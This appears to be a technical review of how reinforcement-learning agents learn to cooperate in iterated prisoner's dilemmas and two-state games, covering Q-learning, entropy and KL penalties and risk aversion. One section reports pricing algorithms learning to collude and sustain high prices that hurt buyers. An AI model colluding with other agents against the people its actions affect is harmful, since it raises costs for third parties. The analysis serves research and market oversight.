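*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2025) states that win-stay, lose-shift is stable only if the discount factor δ is greater than (T − R)/(R − P). With the textbook payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, this threshold equals 1, so no amount of patience makes the rule stable. Whether an experiment finds learners using win-stay, lose-shift may therefore depend on the payoffs the experimenter chose.

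Geng and colleagues obtain the same conditions, when exploration is rare, with actor–critic learning, in which an agent adjusts the probabilities of its moves directly instead of always picking the highest-rated one. They also apply the test to agents who observe only the state of their environment. In one such game, mutual cooperation makes the environment rich in the next round, and any defection makes it poor. The benefit of cooperation is b₁ when the environment is rich and b₂ when it is poor. Unconditional cooperation is stable if δ > c/(b₁ − b₂). With c = 1, b₁ = 3 and b₂ = 1.5, δ must be above 0.67. Because defection lowers the benefit of cooperation in the next round, neither agent needs to retaliate or even to know what its partner did.

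### Why exploration undermines grim trigger

Exploration changes both thresholds. The table applies the exact formulas of Geng and colleagues to the running example:

| Exploration rate ξ | Grim trigger is stable for δ between | Win-stay, lose-shift is stable for δ above |
|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | 0.33 and 1 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.34 and 0.99 | 0.53 |
| 5% | 0.39 and 0.97 | 0.65 |
| 10% | 0.46 and 0.96 | 0.89 |
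| 15% | 0.56 and 0.99 | none is enough |

Grim trigger has an upper limit on δ because a very patient player has reason to test whether cooperation can be restored. A grim-trigger player with one round of memory cooperates whenever both players cooperated in the last round, even if they did so by accident. Suppose that ξ = 1%, δ = 0.999 and cooperation has broken down. If the agent cooperates now, it gives up 1 point, and there is a 1% chance that its partner is exploring and cooperates too, which would restore mutual cooperation. The agent calculates its estimates as if it will always make its own highest-rated move from then on, so in those estimates cooperation lasts until the partner next explores, about 100 rounds later on average. By these estimates, restored cooperation is worth about 177 points more than continued defection, so a 1% chance of it is worth about 1.8 points, which is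 more than the 1 point given up. The agent therefore learns to cooperate after a breakdown instead of punishing permanently.

Making exploration rarer does not solve the problem if players are patient enough, because although a lucky coincidence becomes less likely, the cooperation that follows lasts proportionately longer. But at δ = 0.9, the same attempt gains only 0.16 points, and grim trigger survives.

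Win-stay, lose-shift has no upper limit on δ because it returns to cooperation after one round of mutual defection. But this punishment is so mild that frequent exploration easily obscures it. In the running example, the rule is unstable at any δ when the exploration rate exceeds about 12%, while grim trigger can remain stable at moderate δ. Win-stay, lose-shift is therefore more robust than grim trigger only when agents are patient and rarely explore.

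### Cooperation from too little exploration

Learners can also cooperate where cooperation is neither a best reply nor an equilibrium. Geng and colleagues show this with agents that have no memory and repeatedly play the one-shot donation game, keeping only two estimates, one for each move. Defecting always earns c more than cooperating, and no partner can retaliate, so always defecting is the only rule that passes the stability test.

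Yet if both agents start with the same, sufficiently optimistic estimates, they can end up cooperating most of the time. While both rate cooperating higher than defecting, they cooperate and seldom revise their estimates for defecting. Occasionally an exploratory defection earns 3 and raises that estimate. Once it exceeds the estimate for cooperating, both agents start to defect, so each gets 0 and the estimate for defecting quickly falls again. To each agent, the gain from defecting therefore appears short-lived, although an agent would gain every time it defected alone.

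Geng and colleagues call this state a pseudo-equilibrium, because it lies exactly where the two estimates are equal. In terms of ξ, it exists when

ξ < ½(1 − √(c/b)),

or about 21% in the running example. Their formula implies that the agents cooperate in 98% of rounds at ξ = 1%, in 84% at 10% and in 60% at 20%. Above 21%, the agents try both moves often enough to learn that defecting is better.

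The condition does not involve δ, so agents who care only about the current round would cooperate just as often as those who care about the future. When researchers report that simple learners cooperate, it is therefore worth checking whether the agents could remember their partner's last move and whether more exploration would make the cooperation disappear.

### Noise as a way out of defection

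Always defecting is stable at every δ, so agents who start close to it would stay there if their estimates changed smoothly. In practice, each update uses a limited sample, such as the averages over a batch of B rounds, and is therefore partly random. The random part is proportional to 1/√B, so smaller batches make learning noisier. This noise sometimes moves an agent from one equilibrium's basin of attraction into another's.

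Geng and colleagues tested this in a stag hunt, a one-shot game in which cooperating is the best reply to cooperation and defecting is the best reply to defection. Their payoffs were R = 4, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. All agents started by defecting, and those with smaller batches switched to cooperating sooner.

When exploration is rare, the time agents take to escape from defection grows roughly as exp(0.06B/α), while the time they take to fall out of cooperation grows roughly as exp(4B/α). Escape times grow more slowly because a few lucky trials in a small batch can make cooperation look better than defection. Cooperating among defectors usually earns 0, which is 1 point less than defecting, but it earns 4 when the agent meets another cooperator. Defecting among cooperators is worth 2 points less than cooperating, and its reward varies only between 1 and 2, so luck seldom hides the difference.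 With other payoffs, noise could instead push agents from cooperation into defection.

Geng and colleagues also simulated the repeated donation game with b = 5, c = 1 and δ = 0.999. The agents started by rating defection higher than cooperation in every situation and moved to win-stay, lose-shift. This fits the theory well, because at the final exploration rate grim trigger is stable only up to δ = 0.985. The researchers attribute the escape from defection to sampling noise. That is plausible, but they did not test it by varying the batch size in this game. The agents also began with entirely random play and explored less over time, which may also have helped.

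The same researchers had agents learn which strategy to adopt instead of which move to make. Each agent chose among 100 strategies, each defined by the chance of cooperating after the partner cooperated and the chance of cooperating after the partner defected. The population moved from always defecting, through tit-for-tat, to a generous version of tit-for-tat that forgives about a quarter of defections. It then cycled among several strategies while cooperation stayed close to 100%.

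### Optimistic starting values

Bertrand and colleagues prove that Q-learners can move from always defecting to win-stay, lose-shift without relying on noise, if their starting estimates are optimistic enough. They study self-play, in which both players choose their moves from a single table of estimates that is updated from one player's experience.

Their first result, Theorem 3.2, covers agents that never explore. The agents begin after a round of mutual defection and rate defecting higher in every situation. The theorem also requires some of the estimates to lie between the values of three patterns of play. In the running example with δ = 0.6, mutual defection for ever is worth 0, alternating between mutual defection and mutual cooperation is worth 1.88 (starting with defection), and mutual cooperation for ever is worth 5. The following starting values satisfy the theorem:

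| Last round | Move | Allowed range | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both defected | Cooperate | 0 to 1.88 | 1 |
| Both defected | Defect | above 1, below 3 | 2 |
| Both cooperated | Cooperate | 1.88 to 5 | 3 |
| Both cooperated | Defect | above 3 | 4 |

(The ranges for defecting depend on the example values chosen for cooperating.)

With a step size of 0.1, learning then goes through three phases:

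1. Both players defect and get 0, so the estimate for defecting after mutual defection sinks from 2 towards 0. After 17 rounds it drops below 1, the untouched estimate for cooperating, and the players try cooperation.
2. They now cooperate after mutual defection but still defect after mutual cooperation, a rule that Bertrand and colleagues call lose-shift. Play alternates between the two outcomes. Defecting after mutual cooperation keeps leading to a round with no reward, and its estimate falls from 4 to below 3 within eight rounds.
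3. Cooperating is now the highest-rated move after both outcomes. The players have arrived at win-stay, lose-shift and cooperate from then on, while the estimate for cooperating rises towards 5.

Optimistic estimates work because disappointing rewards lower an agent's estimates only for the moves it actually makes. An agent that expected too little from cooperating would never have tried it. But if an agent's estimate for cooperating after mutual defection were too high relative to its other estimates, the agent might get stuck following a different rule.

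The proof also relies on self-play. Both players use the same table and never explore, so they make the same move in every round. They never receive T or S, the payoffs when only one player defects, so these payoffs don't affect what they learn. If T were 4 instead of 3, the agents would play and learn exactly as before, although win-stay, lose-shift would no longer be stable at any δ. Bertrand and colleagues assume that δ is high enough for the rule to be an equilibrium, but agents that never explore would learn to cooperate even if the rule were not an equilibrium.

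Theorem 3.3 adds exploration, so the agents do experience the payoffs T and S. If the exploration rate and the step size α are small enough, the agents reach either win-stay, lose-shift or lose-shift with probability as close to 1 as desired, in a number of rounds proportional to 1/α. The proof bounds how often the agents explore during that time. With small steps, a few exploratory moves cannot change the ranking of the others, so learning follows nearly the same path as without exploration.

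The theorem does not bound how long agents take to reach a cooperative rule. Two lose-shift players, for example, would eventually change rules because lose-shift isn't stable, but until then they defect in every second round and, in the running example, average 1 point per round instead of 2. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that agents stay with a cooperative rule once they reach it, and agents that keep exploring might later abandon it.

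Bertrand and colleagues ran the algorithm 100 times for each combination of step size and exploration rate, with 2,000 rounds per run and optimistic starting values. Cooperation was more likely when both were small, and no run achieved it at an exploration rate of 20%. They attribute this to win-stay, lose-shift no longer being stable at that rate, but by their own formula it remains stable up to about 26% for the payoffs they used. The agents apparently failed to reach or keep a rule that was still an equilibrium at 20%.

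The preference for small steps is compatible with the finding that erratic learning speeds up the escape from defection, because the two results concern agents with different starting estimates. When the estimates are optimistic, ordinary learning already leads out of defection, and noise can only disrupt it. Agents that start with accurate estimates for always defecting leave defection only if noise disturbs their learning.

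Bertrand and colleagues also tested deep Q-learning, in which a small neural network replaces the table. They couldn't set the network's starting estimates directly, so they first trained it against a partner that moved at random. Always defecting is best against such a partner, and its value is high because the partner cooperates half the time. The network then played against itself while exploration fell from 50% to 1%, and it learned win-stay, lose-shift after about 6,000 training steps. The starting estimates didn't meet the conditions of Theorem 3.2, because cooperating has the same value after mutual defection as after mutual cooperation when the partner ignores the past. The theorem's conditions are therefore sufficient but probably far from necessary.

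### Two separate learners

Agents that meet outside a simulation will seldom use the same table. Two separate learners have different experiences, so their rules can differ at any moment, and each may learn to exploit the other before they establish cooperation. Bertrand and colleagues call self-play the major limitation of their analysis. They cite simulations by Wolfram Barfuss and Janusz Meylahn in which separate learners switched between several rules but played win-stay, lose-shift most often. In simulations by Geng and colleagues, agents with separate tables also learned this rule.

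Zheng and colleagues review a study of two-player games with similar results. The win-stay, lose-shift strategy sustained high cooperation when the learners had a small step size and a high δ. With a large step size, each learner's behaviour became too unpredictable for the other to coordinate with, and they mostly defected. Learners with a small step size cooperated moderately even when they cared little about the future. The pseudo-equilibrium may partly explain this, since it also needs no patience, but these learners were not necessarily in the same situation.

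Cooperation is easier in all of these games than in the running example, where cooperating gives the partner three times what the cooperator gives up. This ratio is 5 in the repeated game of Geng and colleagues, 6 in the study that Zheng and colleagues describe and 9 in the main experiments of Bertrand and colleagues. With a ratio of 9, win-stay, lose-shift needs a δ of only 0.125, and the experiments used 0.6. Their success is weak evidence of how often separate learners would cooperate at δ = 0.6 in the running example, where the threshold is 0.5 and an exploration rate of 5% raises it to 0.65.

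### Agents that test promises

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes a quite different learner, to define rational choice for agents that cannot work out every consequence of what they know. The agent faces a series of decisions, and for each one it picks an option and estimates the reward. It also considers a set of hypotheses, which are procedures that recommend an option and promise a certain reward.

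The agent counts as rational if it meets two requirements:

- Its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its advice. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by an amount that grows without limit.

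An agent can meet both requirements by holding an auction among hypotheses before each decision. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder, subtracts the bid from that hypothesis's wealth, and adds the actual reward. A hypothesis that promises too much runs out of wealth, but a small allowance lets it bid again from time to time.

These agents try to maximise only the current round's reward. Even so, Theorem 5 shows that two of them can end up playing almost any pattern that gives each more than it could guarantee itself with a fixed move. In the running example, an agent can guarantee itself 0 by defecting and mutual cooperation gives each agent 2, so they may cooperate in nearly every round, whatever the value of δ.

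Cooperation survives a hypothesis that recommends defection if the two agents' tests tend to fall in the same rounds, even though defecting on a cooperator earns 3. Suppose the hypothesis promises slightly more than 2. The agent must keep testing it, and can keep rejecting it only if the tests earn less than promised on average. The partner must therefore defect in at least about a third of the test rounds, although it hardly ever defects otherwise. As in the pseudo-equilibrium, each agent rarely sees what it could earn by defecting alone.

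Decision theorists disagree about whether this is a mistake. If the agents' choices are correlated, then when one agent defects its partner usually will too, so cooperating brings more reward. Oesterheld and colleagues note that their agents generally act as evidential decision theory recommends, evaluating an act by what one should expect to happen given that one performs it. They present their theory as a promising model for Douglas Hofstadter's idea of superrationality, which holds that similar reasoners should cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. A defender of the classical view would reply that, in any round, the partner's move is already fixed and defecting earns 1 more than cooperating.

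The theorem shows that such agents can reach cooperation, but not that they are likely to. Mutual cooperation is only one of many patterns the theorem allows. The only general guarantee is that each agent earns at least 0 per round in the long run. The Q-learning results are narrower but more informative about what happens from a given starting point.

### When cooperation harms a third party

Machine learning researchers usually hope that agents will learn to cooperate, but economists who study markets often fear it because cooperation between sellers means high prices. A seller that keeps its price high helps its rival and gives up customers it could have won by undercutting. The sellers' payoffs can therefore form a prisoner's dilemma, but these payoffs do not include the losses of the buyers, who pay the higher prices.

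Bertrand and colleagues report that a third of Amazon's largest third-party sellers were already using pricing algorithms by 2015. In 2020, Emilio Calvano, who also co-authored the self-play theorems, and three colleagues published *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. It showed that Q-learning agents in a simulated market can learn to sustain high prices by rewarding and punishing each other, without being instructed to collude.

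Assad and colleagues (2024) studied a real market, petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software based on machine learning spread after 2017. Profit margins rose only where several competing stations had adopted the software. If it had only helped stations judge demand better, a lone adopter should have gained too, so the pattern suggests that the algorithms affected each other. But profit margins alone cannot show which rule the software had learned, or whether it punished price cuts.

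Agents without memory may keep prices high because they explore too little, as in the pseudo-equilibrium, and they cannot respond to a rival's price cut. Agents that remember the last round can learn to retaliate, which makes undercutting unprofitable. Bertrand and colleagues regard this as the stronger form of collusion, since no seller gains by departing from it. An investigator who wants to prevent high prices could tell the two cases apart by making one agent cut its price and watching whether the other responds.

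Forcing the agents to explore more would disrupt some forms of cooperation before others. In the running example, an exploration rate of 15% rules out win-stay, lose-shift, but grim trigger remains stable for a wide range of δ, and agents without memory still cooperate in about 74% of rounds. The rate must exceed about 27% before both rules are unstable at every δ, and by then the pseudo-equilibrium has disappeared too. Exploring that much would cause sellers to make frequent pricing errors, and they would have little reason to choose it themselves.

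## Agents trained with an entropy penalty

An agent with a fixed exploration rate makes the wrong move equally often whether the mistake lowers its payoff a little or a lot. Many designers of learning agents instead add a regulariser that penalises a policy for being too concentrated on one action. The agent then keeps trying the alternatives, but it tries a bad action less often the more that action lowers its payoff. Such an agent's choices are partly random, so it sometimes cooperates without preferring to.

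### From the penalty to random choice

The regulariser measures unpredictability by entropy. For an agent that cooperates with probability x, entropy is

H = −x log x − (1 − x) log(1 − x).

The agent maximises its expected payoff plus ηH, where H is the entropy of its choice of move and η is the entropy weight. H is 0 if the agent always makes the same move and reaches its maximum, 0.69, if the agent chooses between its two moves with equal probability.

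Let the gap be the value of cooperating minus the value of defecting. Raising x slightly changes the expected payoff at a rate equal to the gap, and changes entropy at the rate −log(x/(1−x)). At the best x the two effects cancel, so

log(x/(1−x)) = gap/η, or x = 1/(1 + exp(−gap/η)).

Economists call this rule logit choice. Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, describe its two extremes. As the penalty vanishes the agent simply picks the better action, and as the penalty grows the agent approaches a coin toss. (They and many others work with 1/η, which they call precision or rationality.)

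In the one-shot running example, the gap is −c = −1 whatever the partner does, so the agent cooperates with probability 1/(1 + exp(1/η)). That is 2% at η = 0.25, 12% at η = 0.5, 27% at η = 1 and 45% at η = 5. At η = 1, cooperating 27% of the time lowers the agent's expected payoff by 0.27 points and adds 0.58 to its objective through entropy. No value of η takes cooperation above one half, because the penalty favours equal probabilities and the payoffs favour defection. Two such agents earn more than two perfect maximisers (0.54 points each at η = 1, instead of 0), but each would earn more by defecting.

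In most games the gap depends on what the partner does, and the partner also chooses at random. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, define a quantal response equilibrium as a set of mutually consistent choice probabilities, where each player responds imperfectly to payoffs and assumes that the others do too. With the textbook payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the gap is −(1 + x) if the partner cooperates with probability x. Under the logit formula with η = 1, the only equilibrium has each player cooperating with probability 0.23. McKelvey and Palfrey prove that logit equilibria approach Nash equilibria as the errors vanish, and that in almost all games this process selects a single Nash equilibrium. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection.

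This model can't explain why people sometimes cooperate more than half the time. Kozitsina, Kozitsin and Menshikov (2022), in *Mutual cooperation and tolerance to defection in the context of socialization*, analyse experiments in which twelve strangers played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, got to know each other, and then played again in groups of six. Cooperation was 22% before socialising and 58% after. To fit the 58%, they let players choose two probabilities of cooperating, one for after the partner has cooperated and one for after the partner has defected. Cooperation in the logit equilibria of this game can exceed 50%, but only when rationality is low, so they conclude that socialising makes people less rational. A simpler explanation is that people who had just got to know each other cared about each other's payoffs. Their model also doesn't explain the behaviour of the players who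 cooperated most.

### When defection damages the environment

Entropy can do more when cooperating now can improve players' later payoffs. A second paper by Geng, Chen and colleagues, *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026), studies a donation game in an environment with two states. In the good state A, the game has its usual payoffs. The environment stays in A if both players cooperate and moves to a degraded state B if either defects. In B, both players get 0 whatever they do, and the environment recovers with probability q each round. As in their game with rich and poor environments, the agents see only the state, and the change of state punishes defection.

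Write V_A and V_B for the values of being in each state, and p for the probability that the partner cooperates in A. Cooperating costs c now, whatever the partner does. It keeps the environment in A only if the partner cooperates too, whereas defecting always leads to B. The gap is therefore

gap = −c + δp(V_A − V_B).

The difference V_A − V_B itself depends on how much the players cooperate. If both cooperate with probability p, then

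V_A = (b − c)p + δ[p²V_A + (1 − p²)V_B],

V_B = δ[qV_A + (1 − q)V_B].

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

V_A − V_B = (b − c)p / (1 + δq − δp²).

So p affects the gap in two ways. When a partner cooperates more often, the player's own cooperation is more likely to preserve the good state, and that state is also worth more to players who cooperate more. With Geng and colleagues' parameters (b = 5, c = 1, q = 0.05 and δ = 0.9), the gap is −1 at p = 0, −0.77 at p = 0.25, +0.10 at p = 0.5, +2.76 at p = 0.75 and +23.8 at p = 1.

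Two opposite outcomes can therefore both be stable. If both players nearly always defect, preserving the environment alone is hopeless and each does better by defecting. If both nearly always cooperate, a defection throws away a valuable state for 20 rounds on average. Without entropy, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium when

δ ≥ c/(b − qc),

which is 0.20 with these numbers and 0.34 in the running example, where b = 3. The second figure is almost the same as the grim-trigger threshold of 1/3, and would equal it if the environment never recovered. Mutual defection is an equilibrium at every δ.

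### How a moderate penalty removes defection

Geng and colleagues again use actor–critic agents, whose critic estimates the value of each move while the actor adjusts the probabilities. When the critic learns much faster than the actor, the log-odds of cooperating, z = log(p/(1−p)), change at a rate proportional to

gap − ηz.

Without the penalty, every past gap permanently affects z, so an agent that has defected for a long time has a very strong preference for defecting and would need just as long to lose it. With the penalty, old preferences fade over a time proportional to 1/η, and the agent keeps a strong preference only while the gap is large enough to sustain it.

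The gap can't fall below −1 in this game, so in the long run z can't stay below −1/η. However much the partner defects, the agent ends up cooperating at least as often as in the one-shot game. At η = 1.5 this minimum is 34%. If both agents cooperate 34% of the time, the gap shrinks from −1 to −0.56, and at that gap an agent cooperates 41% of the time. Repeating the calculation gives 44%, 47% and 49%, after which the gap turns positive and cooperation climbs to almost 100%. At η = 0.5 the minimum is 12%, and repeating the calculation raises the rate only to 13%.

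The penalty hardly disturbs cooperation once the agents have reached it. At η = 1.5, cooperating is then worth so much more than defecting that the chance of a defection is less than one in a million. An agent with a fixed exploration rate of 34% would try cooperation among defectors as often as these agents do, but it would also defect on cooperators a third of the time.

To tell which equilibria learning can settle on, Geng and colleagues prove that an equilibrium is stable exactly when η exceeds the rate at which small changes in the agents' preferences reinforce themselves through the values. (Formally, every eigenvalue of the matrix describing this feedback must have a real part below η.) In the two-state dilemma this works out to

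p(1 − p) × (slope of the gap with respect to p) < η.

At η = 0.5 there are three equilibria, with cooperation rates of 13%, 47% and almost 100%. The left side is 0.11 at the first and close to 0 at the last, so both are stable. It is 1.23 at the middle one, which is unstable. For agents who start out alike, the middle equilibrium separates the two basins of attraction.

The table gives the stable rates of cooperation in the good state, and the starting rate that two similar agents must exceed to reach almost full cooperation. The four values of η are the ones Geng and colleagues illustrate. The last two columns show the results of the same formulas for the running example.

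| η | Stable rates, b = 5 | Starting rate needed, b = 5 | Stable rates, b = 3 | Starting rate needed, b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% and 100% | 47% | 13% and 100% | 69% |
| 1.5 | 100% | any | 38% and 100% | 88% |
| 3 | 52% and 100% | 82% | 45% | none is enough |
| 5.5 | 51% | none is enough | 48% | none is enough |

For b = 5, the phase diagrams of Geng and colleagues show the same pattern when the two agents start with different policies. At η = 0.5, about half of starting points lead to cooperation. At η = 1.5, all of them do, except those with policies that rule out one of the moves entirely. This is cooperation in the strongest of the three senses, as the outcome that learning reaches.

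By the formulas above, defection stops being a stable outcome once η exceeds 0.89. A new stable outcome, in which the agents behave almost at random, appears at η = 1.96 and is the only one above 4.66. At η = 5.5, two agents who began by cooperating fully would each soon be defecting in more than 1% of rounds. This is enough to degrade the environment about once every 40 rounds, and each collapse lasts 20 rounds on average. The collapses make the good state less valuable, so the agents cooperate less, which causes more collapses. The agents end up in the good state only 6% of the time and earn 0.13 points per round instead of 4.

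A designer who doesn't know the right η could start with a high value and lower it slowly. For b = 5, the agents would cooperate a little over half the time until η fell to 1.96, then move to almost full cooperation and stay there as η approached zero.

In the running example, however, the same schedule would lead to defection. The reason is that a very strong penalty makes both agents toss coins, so what matters is whether cooperating pays against a partner who does. It does when

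δ > 4c/(b − 4qc).

For b = 5 this threshold is 0.83. For b = 3 it is 1.43, which is higher than any possible δ, so at every η there is a stable outcome in which the agents defect more often than they cooperate. The last column of the table shows that the penalty only makes cooperation harder to reach. At δ = 0.9, an entropy weight can remove the defecting outcome only if the benefit of cooperation is more than 4.6 times its cost.

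These results come from equations that describe slow learning with accurate value estimates. Agents that learn in large or noisy steps may jump between outcomes that are separate in the equations. Simulations of a different dilemma point the same way. *MAPPO-LCR* (2025) trains agents on a grid to play public goods games, in which players' contributions are multiplied by a factor r and then shared. With r below 5, cooperation emerged only when the entropy weight was above 0.01, and a larger weight let it emerge at lower r. With r above 5, a large weight slowed the spread of full cooperation because agents kept defecting at random. The paper attributes the benefit at low r to cooperative moves that agents happen to sample early in training. Its agents share a critic that learns from everyone's experience, so this is weaker evidence about agents that learn separately.

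An entropy penalty also steadies learning in games where players can't gain by cooperating. Geng and colleagues show this with a two-state version of matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they don't. They prove that without the penalty, learning can never settle on an equilibrium in which both players randomise in every state. At δ = 0.95, learning without the penalty becomes chaotic, and starting policies that differ by 0.001 drift far apart. With η = 0.1, agents from ten random starting points all converged to choosing each side of the coin with equal probability. Convergence under an entropy penalty is therefore not, by itself, evidence that agents cooperate.

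### Adding risk aversion

Entropy alone guarantees a single equilibrium only if η is large enough for the game's payoffs, which the designer may not know. Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024), in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, remove this dependence on the payoffs by adding a second departure from perfect rationality. Their players dislike the uncertainty that comes from their partner's random choices.

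A risk-averse player in this model acts as if an imagined adversary chose the partner's policy to hurt the player. The adversary is penalized for moving away from the partner's real policy, and this penalty is smaller for more risk-averse players. If the partner cooperates 90% of the time in the running example, a player with the most common penalty and a risk-aversion parameter τ of 1 behaves as if the partner cooperated only 31% of the time. A risk-averse quantal response equilibrium is a pair of policies in which each player does as well as it can under this pessimistic assumption, with an entropy or similar penalty on its own policy.

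The adversaries make the equilibrium easier to compute. Each player is now in a zero-sum contest with its own adversary, and its real partner affects it only through the adversary's penalty. The payoffs then drop out of the condition for efficient computation. For two players with an entropy penalty and one particular measure of distance, the condition is

η₁τ₁ × η₂τ₂ ≥ 1,

so two identical players need ητ ≥ 1. Players who meet it can find an equilibrium of any one-shot game by simple learning procedures that guarantee little regret about not having stuck to a single action. Computing an ordinary Nash equilibrium is believed to be intractable in general. Mazumdar and colleagues extend the result to games with changing states and a fixed number of rounds. They don't guarantee that the equilibrium is unique.

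In *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics*, Zhang and Mazumdar (2025) do guarantee uniqueness, under somewhat different conditions. The penalties must curve each player's objective strongly enough to outweigh the players' influence on each other through the adversaries' penalties. Each round's equilibrium is then unique for any payoffs, and small changes in the payoffs move it only slightly. They use this to design a form of Q-learning that converges in every two-player general-sum game with states and discounting, provided δ is low enough. The algorithm computes the equilibrium for both players together at each update, so it suits a designer who controls both agents.

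The limit on δ is severe. If each player has two actions, convergence is guaranteed for

δ ≤ α/(α + 5.66L),

where α measures the curvature that the penalties supply and L is the steepest slope of the adversary's penalty. A penalty whose slope never exceeds L can't curve very strongly over the whole range of policies, and α can be at most 1.41L. The theorem therefore never applies to δ above 0.2. Two-state dilemmas need at least 0.202 for b = 5 and 0.34 for b = 3 before mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even without penalties. In these games, the convergence guarantee covers only players who are too impatient to cooperate.

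None of these theorems implies that the equilibrium is cooperative, and in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma it can't be. Defecting earns more than cooperating against every policy the adversary might choose, so pessimism gives no reason to cooperate. In the donation game, the gap is exactly −c for any degree of risk aversion, and the players cooperate with the same probability as before, 27% at η = 1.

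In the two-state dilemma, risk aversion makes cooperation less attractive because cooperating is a gamble. It preserves the environment only if the partner cooperates too, while the effect of defecting on the environment is certain. An adversary that lowers the imagined p shrinks the gap. Risk aversion could favour cooperation in a game where defecting was the gamble, for example because the partner might retaliate.

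The experiments don't settle when these agents prefer to cooperate, because few of them involve a conflict between individual and joint interests. Mazumdar and colleagues fit people's average play in 13 laboratory games similar to matching pennies, and the fitted parameters satisfy the conditions for efficient computation. They also train two agents to cross a grid beside a cliff, where coming close to each other makes a fall more likely. The more risk-averse agent keeps out of the other's way, even if that means not reaching its goal.

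In a follow-up, *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion*, Zhang and Mazumdar (2026) weaken the conditions for a unique equilibrium and prove that an actor–critic method converges. They report steadier learning in three test games, including a cooperation task on a grid. They point out that a designer usually can't change the game but can choose how risk-averse and how random the agents are.

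A unique equilibrium is more obviously useful when the agents already share a goal and only need to agree on how to reach it. Teams of language models, for example, can fail because some members divide up a task while others expect to debate it. In *DICE*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) apply an entropy penalty to such teams and prove that the equilibrium is unique if the penalty outweighs the agents' influence on each other. They report average gains of 4.3 percentage points on reasoning and planning tasks when they adjust only the prompts, and 8.5 points when they also train the models.

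In a social dilemma, a penalty strong enough to meet this kind of condition can be too strong for cooperation. In the two-state dilemma with b = 5, the condition requires η above 6.4, where the only equilibrium has both players cooperating about half the time. Cooperation is the only stable outcome when η is between 0.89 and 1.96, which is too low to satisfy the condition.

### Penalties for leaving a reference policy

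An entropy penalty is a special case of a penalty on the distance from a reference policy. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a policy that cooperates with probability x and a reference that cooperates with probability x₀, it is

x log(x/x₀) + (1 − x) log((1 − x)/(1 − x₀)).

If the reference is a coin toss, this equals 0.69 − H, so penalising it has the same effect as rewarding entropy. With any other reference, the best policy satisfies

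log-odds of cooperating = log-odds under the reference + gap/η.

The limit of one half no longer applies. If the reference cooperates 90% of the time, the agent in the one-shot running example cooperates 77% of the time at η = 1, 55% at η = 0.5 and 14% at η = 0.25. It cooperates more often than not whenever η is above 0.46. Cooperating this often is a best reply under the penalised objective, but the preference for cooperating comes entirely from the reference, since defecting still earns 1 point more.

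In the two-state dilemma, the reference can also change which action the agents learn to prefer for its payoff. Cooperating must now give the higher payoff when both players follow the reference, rather than when both toss coins as in the earlier condition. In the running example with δ = 0.9 and q = 0.05, this holds if the reference cooperates more than 62% of the time. If the reference cooperates 75% of the time, any η above 0.45 removes the defecting outcome that no entropy penalty could remove. The agents then cooperate more often than the reference does, almost always at η = 0.5 and 98% of the time at η = 3, because the good state gives them an additional incentive to cooperate. A reference that usually defects makes defection harder to escape, so the designer must already have a fairly cooperative policy to use as the reference.

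Geng and colleagues note that language model developers use the same kind of penalty in reinforcement learning, with an earlier version of the model as the reference. The penalty keeps the new model close to the earlier one and also determines how quickly the preferences the model learns in training fade.

They also warn that the result may not carry over to behaviour that takes many steps. Their agents can cooperate with a single move, so a little randomness is enough for them to try it. A language model acts by producing long sequences of words, and more randomness in the choice of each word may disrupt a cooperative plan before its effect on the model's reward can be observed.

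## Agents penalised for losing future value

An entropy penalty makes an agent try both moves, whatever they lead to. A designer who wants cooperation could instead use a regulariser that makes the agent give more weight to the continuation value it loses by defecting. An impatient agent gives that loss too little weight.

### The penalty in the grim-trigger condition

Suppose that before each move the agent compares the continuation values of cooperating and defecting. If a move leaves it with less than the other would, the agent subtracts the difference again, multiplied by the future-loss weight λ. Defecting on a grim-trigger partner destroys δ(R − P)/(1 − δ), so cooperating is at least as good when

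T − R ≤ (1 + λ)(δ/(1 − δ))(R − P).

In the running example, this condition becomes δ ≥ 1/(3 + 2λ). The threshold falls from 1/3 without the penalty to 1/5 at λ = 1 and 1/9 at λ = 3. At δ = 1/4 without the penalty, defecting is worth 3 and cooperating for ever is worth 2.67, so the agent defects. Defecting loses 0.67 of continuation value. At λ = 1 the agent subtracts another 0.67 for this loss, values defection at 2.33 and cooperates.

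Subtracting λ times the loss ranks the two moves in the same order as multiplying both continuation values by 1 + λ, so the penalised agent behaves like a more patient one. With δ = 1/4 and λ = 1, it responds to grim trigger as an ordinary agent with δ = 0.4 would. The threat of punishment also remains credible, because neither move incurs a penalty once somebody has defected.

Mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium between penalised agents, but only under the penalised objective. At δ = 1/4, each would still earn 0.33 more in actual payoffs by defecting.

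The extra weight also makes an agent easier to exploit. Suppose the partner defects every second round and threatens to defect for ever if the agent ever does so itself. The agent averages 0.5 points per round by putting up with this. The table shows how patient it must be to do so, next to the thresholds for the two cooperative strategies:

| Future-loss weight λ | Grim trigger | Win-stay, lose-shift | Putting up with exploitation |
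|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.62 |

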